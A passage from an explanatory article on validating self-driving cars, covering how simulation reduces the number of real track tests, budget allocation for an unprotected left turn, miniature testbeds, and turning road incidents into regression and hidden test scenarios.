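where s² is the variance of the real results. Without simulation, it would be s²/n. If the stopping distances in the example have a standard deviation of 1 metre and r is 0.9, simulation reduces the standard error from 10 centimetres to 4.5. To do that with track tests alone would take about 500 of them instead of 100.

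With very many simulations, the number of real tests needed for a given precision depends only on r:

| Correlation between real and simulated results | Real tests needed, for every 100 without simulation |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 2 |

A correlation of 0.9 between simulated and real results cuts the number of real tests needed by about 80%, but a correlation of 0.5 cuts it by only 25%. Pass/fail results tend to have correlations nearer the lower figure. In the earlier example, a car passed 900 of 1,000 simulated tests, then failed 45 of those 900 physically and 45 of the other 100. Although 95% of the simulated passes were right, the correlation between the simulated and physical verdicts is only 0.42, which would save 18% of the real tests. Distances and times usually carry more information, because a pass/fail verdict doesn't distinguish a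 stop 10 centimetres short of the pedestrian from one 5 metres short.

Simulations are cheap but not free, so a developer also has to decide how many to run. If a real test costs c₁ and a simulated one c₂, the most precise estimate for the money comes from running

[r/√(1 − r²)] × √(c₁/c₂)

simulations for every real test. With r at 0.8, a track run at $100 and a simulation at 5 cents, that is about 60. Those 60 simulations cost $3. So for this purpose most of the tests are simulated, but about 97% of the running cost goes to the track.

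### Measured savings

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on real driving. A simulator built at NVIDIA reconstructed recorded scenes in three dimensions and ran the same driving software in them. For 138 recorded events at intersections, the researchers compared how close the car came to another vehicle in reality and in the reconstruction, then added 781 simulations. The variance of the estimated average fell by 82.9%. Without simulation, the same precision would have required 807 real events.

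The correlation in that experiment was 0.995, so high that the number of simulations limited the reduction in variance. The variance formula implies that unlimited simulations would have cut the variance by about 99%. On curvy roads, with 75 real events and 423 further simulations, the variance fell by 69.5%.

These results are probably near the best the method can do, because a reconstruction of a particular drive, with the same software in control, should closely match that drive. The same researchers tried the method on a four-legged robot, measuring how accurately it walked at a requested speed. The correlation was 0.07, and 400 additional simulations reduced the variance by only 0.3%. They then used 50 of their 200 paired tests to train a model that predicted the real result from the simulated one and the requested speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but they could not also use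 those 50 tests in the estimate, and the net reduction in variance was about 6%.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) used a closely related method with robot arms and needed 20% to 25% fewer physical trials. They also give an example in which simulation did not help at all because it differed too much from reality.

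Pairing can be impractical, for instance when most of a company's road data comes from last year's software. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network on such data, along with data from simulations and other cities, to predict how the current car will perform in a given situation. It averages the network's predictions over many situations from the target area, then corrects the average using the network's errors on real tests of the current car that were left out of training. This reduced the variance by up to 38.4% in experiments on driving and robot arms. That is a much smaller reduction than *Sim2Val*'s best, but the method uses data that a developer would otherwise have to throw away.

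### When the correlation misleads

All these methods depend on choosing the real tests fairly. Suppose a simulator overestimates the gap between the stopped car and the pedestrian by 10 centimetres on dry days and 1.5 metres on wet nights, and the car does a fifth of its driving on wet nights and the rest on dry days. The average overestimate is then 38 centimetres. A developer who stages all the track tests on dry days will correct for only 10, so the estimate will still be 28 centimetres too optimistic. Running more dry-day tests will narrow the confidence interval but won't reduce this error.

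Test teams usually pick situations that are easy to stage or look interesting, and Luo and colleagues mention such selection among the limitations of *Sim2Val*. Badithela and colleagues instead draw up the full list of situations first and choose at random which ones to test physically. A team can deliberately test wet nights more often than they occur in traffic, but it then has to give each one less weight, as in importance sampling.

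Easy cases can also exaggerate the correlation. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that software's errors on recorded data correlate even more weakly with its driving performance in closed-loop tests than earlier work had found. It attributes this to the software performing worse in difficult or rare situations. Giving more weight to situations where the software was uncertain raised the correlation by 13% in CARLA.

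A software update can also make the measured r, and the b based on it, out of date. Suppose a developer measured r as 0.9 on an old release and set b accordingly, and an update to the perception software then lowers r to 0.3. If the real and simulated results have the same spread, keeping the old b makes the variance 27% higher than it would be without simulation. If the developer also uses the old r to calculate the confidence interval, a stated 95% interval will contain the true value only about 55% of the time.

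The remedy is to recalculate both numbers from paired tests of the current release, so every release needs some new track tests. A handful won't be enough, because if 20 pairs give a correlation of 0.5, the true value could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.77.

Even a precise average gives little information about rare failures. A car that stops 2 metres short of pedestrians on average might do so every time, or might usually stop 2.1 metres short and hit one pedestrian in a hundred. Control variates help most with measuring ordinary performance. For rare crashes, a developer still needs a targeted search, importance sampling or a great many miles of driving.

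### An unprotected left turn on a budget of $250,000

In countries that drive on the right, an unprotected left turn crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow to hold that traffic back. Suppose a developer wants to show that its car can make this turn on dry city streets by day, and has $250,000 to spend. The prices and results in this example are invented. The developer first breaks the claim into parts.

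| What the car has to do | What has to be real | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a long enough gap in the traffic | Planning software | SiL |
| Detect an oncoming car behind a van that is waiting to turn | Sensors and perception software | Closed track |
| Clear the junction as quickly as planned | Motor, steering and tyres | Closed track |
| Cope with drivers who wave it through or speed up | Other people | Public road |

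The developer then divides the money as follows.

| Method | Fixed cost | Tests | Price per test | Total | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $60,000 | 200,000 | $0.05 | $70,000 | 28% |
| Closed track | $30,000 | 700 | $100 | $100,000 | 40% |
| Public road, with a safety driver | $20,000 | 10,000 turns | $6 | $80,000 | 32% |

The road price assumes $3 a mile and a route with one such turn every two miles.

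Engineers use the first 176,000 simulations to search for failures. They stage 150 of the failures and near-failures on the track, fix the ones that also occur there, and then stop changing the software. Next, they do 400 track runs of situations chosen at random from those the track can reproduce. In each run, they measure the seconds between the car clearing the junction and the oncoming car arriving. They also simulate the same 400 situations and 23,600 others.

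Those 24,000 simulations cost $1,200. If r is 0.8, they make the 400 track runs as informative about the average margin as 1,079 track runs alone. The extra 679 runs would cost about $68,000. Doubling the number of simulations would add almost nothing, because the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between the simulator and the car. If r were only 0.3, the simulations would add as much information as just 39 extra track runs. The simulator would then be a poor way to save on track tests, though it might still be worth its $60,000 for the faults it finds.

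The car then makes its 10,000 turns in traffic. The developer keeps 150 track runs in reserve, because the road stage will probably reveal something that needs fixing.

A developer that spent the whole budget on one method could run more tests but answer fewer questions. The budget would cover 3.8 million simulations, which would provide no measurements of the physical car. Alternatively, it would cover 2,200 track runs, all with professional drivers following instructions, or about 38,000 turns in traffic. If an oncoming car is hidden behind a van once in 500 turns, the test car would meet that situation in traffic about 77 times, and the developer couldn't choose when. The track team can stage it 100 times for $10,000.

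If the car completes all 10,000 road turns without a failure, the zero-failure bound puts its failure rate below about 3 in 10,000. This is useful before a small supervised pilot, but it doesn't prove that the car is as safe as a human driver. If human drivers crashed once in a million such turns, showing with 95% confidence that the car matches them would take 3 million turns without a crash and cost $18 million.

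### When to pay for a miniature testbed

The left-turn programme doesn't include model cars, because none of its four parts needs them. They are better suited to testing cooperative merging. Suppose five cars on a motorway agree by radio on which of them will make room for a sixth joining from a slip road. The developer claims that two cars never try to use the same gap, even when messages arrive late or not at all.

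With six full-size cars and a safety driver in each, one track run might cost $600, so $60,000 would pay for 100 runs. If a fault appears once in 200 merges, the developer has only a 39% chance of seeing it. The developer could instead spend $20,000 on six model cars and their equipment, assuming the laboratory already has tracking cameras. Another $10,000 would pay for 5,000 miniature runs at $2 each, which would take about ten working days at a minute per run. The fault would almost certainly appear at least once, and the remaining $30,000 would pay for 50 full-size runs to check the corrected rules.

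Simulation should still come first because it can test millions of merges with lost messages for very little money. The model cars add physical radios, clocks and processors, with delays that nobody thought to simulate. Klüner and colleagues argue for testing at small scale because it is easy to test several vehicles together and a failure has minor consequences. The engineers would have to keep speeds, delays and accelerations in proportion, and deliberately drop some messages because an indoor network is more reliable than one on a motorway. If all 50 full-size merges then succeed, that by itself shows only that fewer than about 6% fail, so the case would rest largely on the argument that the fault was in the rules and does not depend on the size of the cars.

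A miniature testbed would be a waste of money for testing whether a car detects pedestrians in dark clothing at night. A model pedestrian can fill the right number of pixels, but its visibility depends on the headlamps, the camera and the cloth, which all differ from those at full scale. A pass would therefore not show that the full-size car can detect a real pedestrian.

The developer could instead spend $35,000 on 250 night runs on a track, including setup. Another $15,000 would pay people to label pedestrians in night-time recordings, so that engineers can check whether the software detects them. In each track run, engineers would record the distance at which the software first detected the dummy. At 50 km/h, a car with a half-second reaction time needs about 19 metres to stop on dry asphalt. If detection distances are normally distributed, with a mean of 32 metres and a standard deviation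 of 6, the car will detect the pedestrian too late to stop about 1.5% of the time.

The last $10,000 would pay for simulations that skip the camera images and give the planner a pedestrian at the detection distances measured on the track, since detection is hard to simulate. These simulations could vary the car's speed and the pedestrian's path thousands of times. They would be least reliable for short detection distances. The car would detect the pedestrian at less than 19 metres in only about four of the 250 runs, and real detection failures may be more common than a normal distribution predicts.

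The reversing truck test in the SUNRISE study also involved a camera and difficult light, but a scale model was suitable. The sun was real, and glare depends on the angle of the light and the camera's lens, which the truck's small size did not affect.

### From a road incident to a simulated scenario

Some of the most valuable tests begin as surprises on the road. Suppose that during the 10,000 left turns an oncoming driver slows down and flashes the headlights to let the test car go. The car starts to turn, stops halfway, and blocks the junction until the safety driver takes over. The developer can use this event in several ways:

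1. Engineers rebuild the scene in the simulator and run the same software in it. If the simulated car doesn't hesitate, the simulator lacks something that mattered, and they have to correct that before they can test a fix.
2. Once they can reproduce the failure, they vary it. The other driver slows down earlier, brakes harder or changes their mind.
3. They change the driving software, then rerun both the new scenarios and all the old ones. Waymo's 2025 update, which made its cars drive past stopped school buses, shows how one change can upset a feature that used to work.
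4. They stage a few versions on the track with the new software.
5. They update the traffic model. If six drivers in 10,000 turns gave way like this, simulated drivers should do so about as often.

The last step is easy to forget because the fault already seems fixed, but without it the simulator will keep underestimating how often the car meets such drivers.

The SUNRISE framework includes a version of this loop. Developers would select scenarios that fit their ODD from a continuously updated database of real traffic. The truck study had no such database, so the researchers built their scenarios from the Volvo's recordings and an experienced driver's advice. That was manageable in a fenced yard at 3 km/h, but they acknowledge that collecting scenarios for public roads, and knowing when the collection is complete, is harder.

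Rerunning a growing library of past failures helps catch old faults that return, but the pass rate is a misleading measure of how the car will handle new situations. Suppose a car fails 50 of 1,000 scenarios, or 5%. The engineers correct each failure narrowly, perhaps by making the car wait longer at one type of junction. The car now passes all 1,000, yet it may still fail nearly 5% of situations it has never met. A neural network trained on the library can also learn to pass those scenarios without improving much on new ones, even if no one intends it.

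The developer can guard against this by setting aside some scenarios that the engineers never see. If the car passes 300 hidden scenarios drawn at random from the ODD, its failure rate in such situations is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. But a hidden set works properly only once. If the engineers study a failure, that scenario has to join the open library and a new one has to replace it. Even if they see only the scores, a team that tries 30 versions and keeps the one with the best hidden score has begun to tune the car to the hidden tests.

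Recent road driving is the best source of replacements for the hidden tests, because the engineers couldn't have tuned the software to events that hadn't happened yet. The replacements should include a random sample of ordinary driving as well as incidents. A hidden set of incidents alone would help compare two releases on hard cases, but its failure rate wouldn't measure how often the car fails in traffic.
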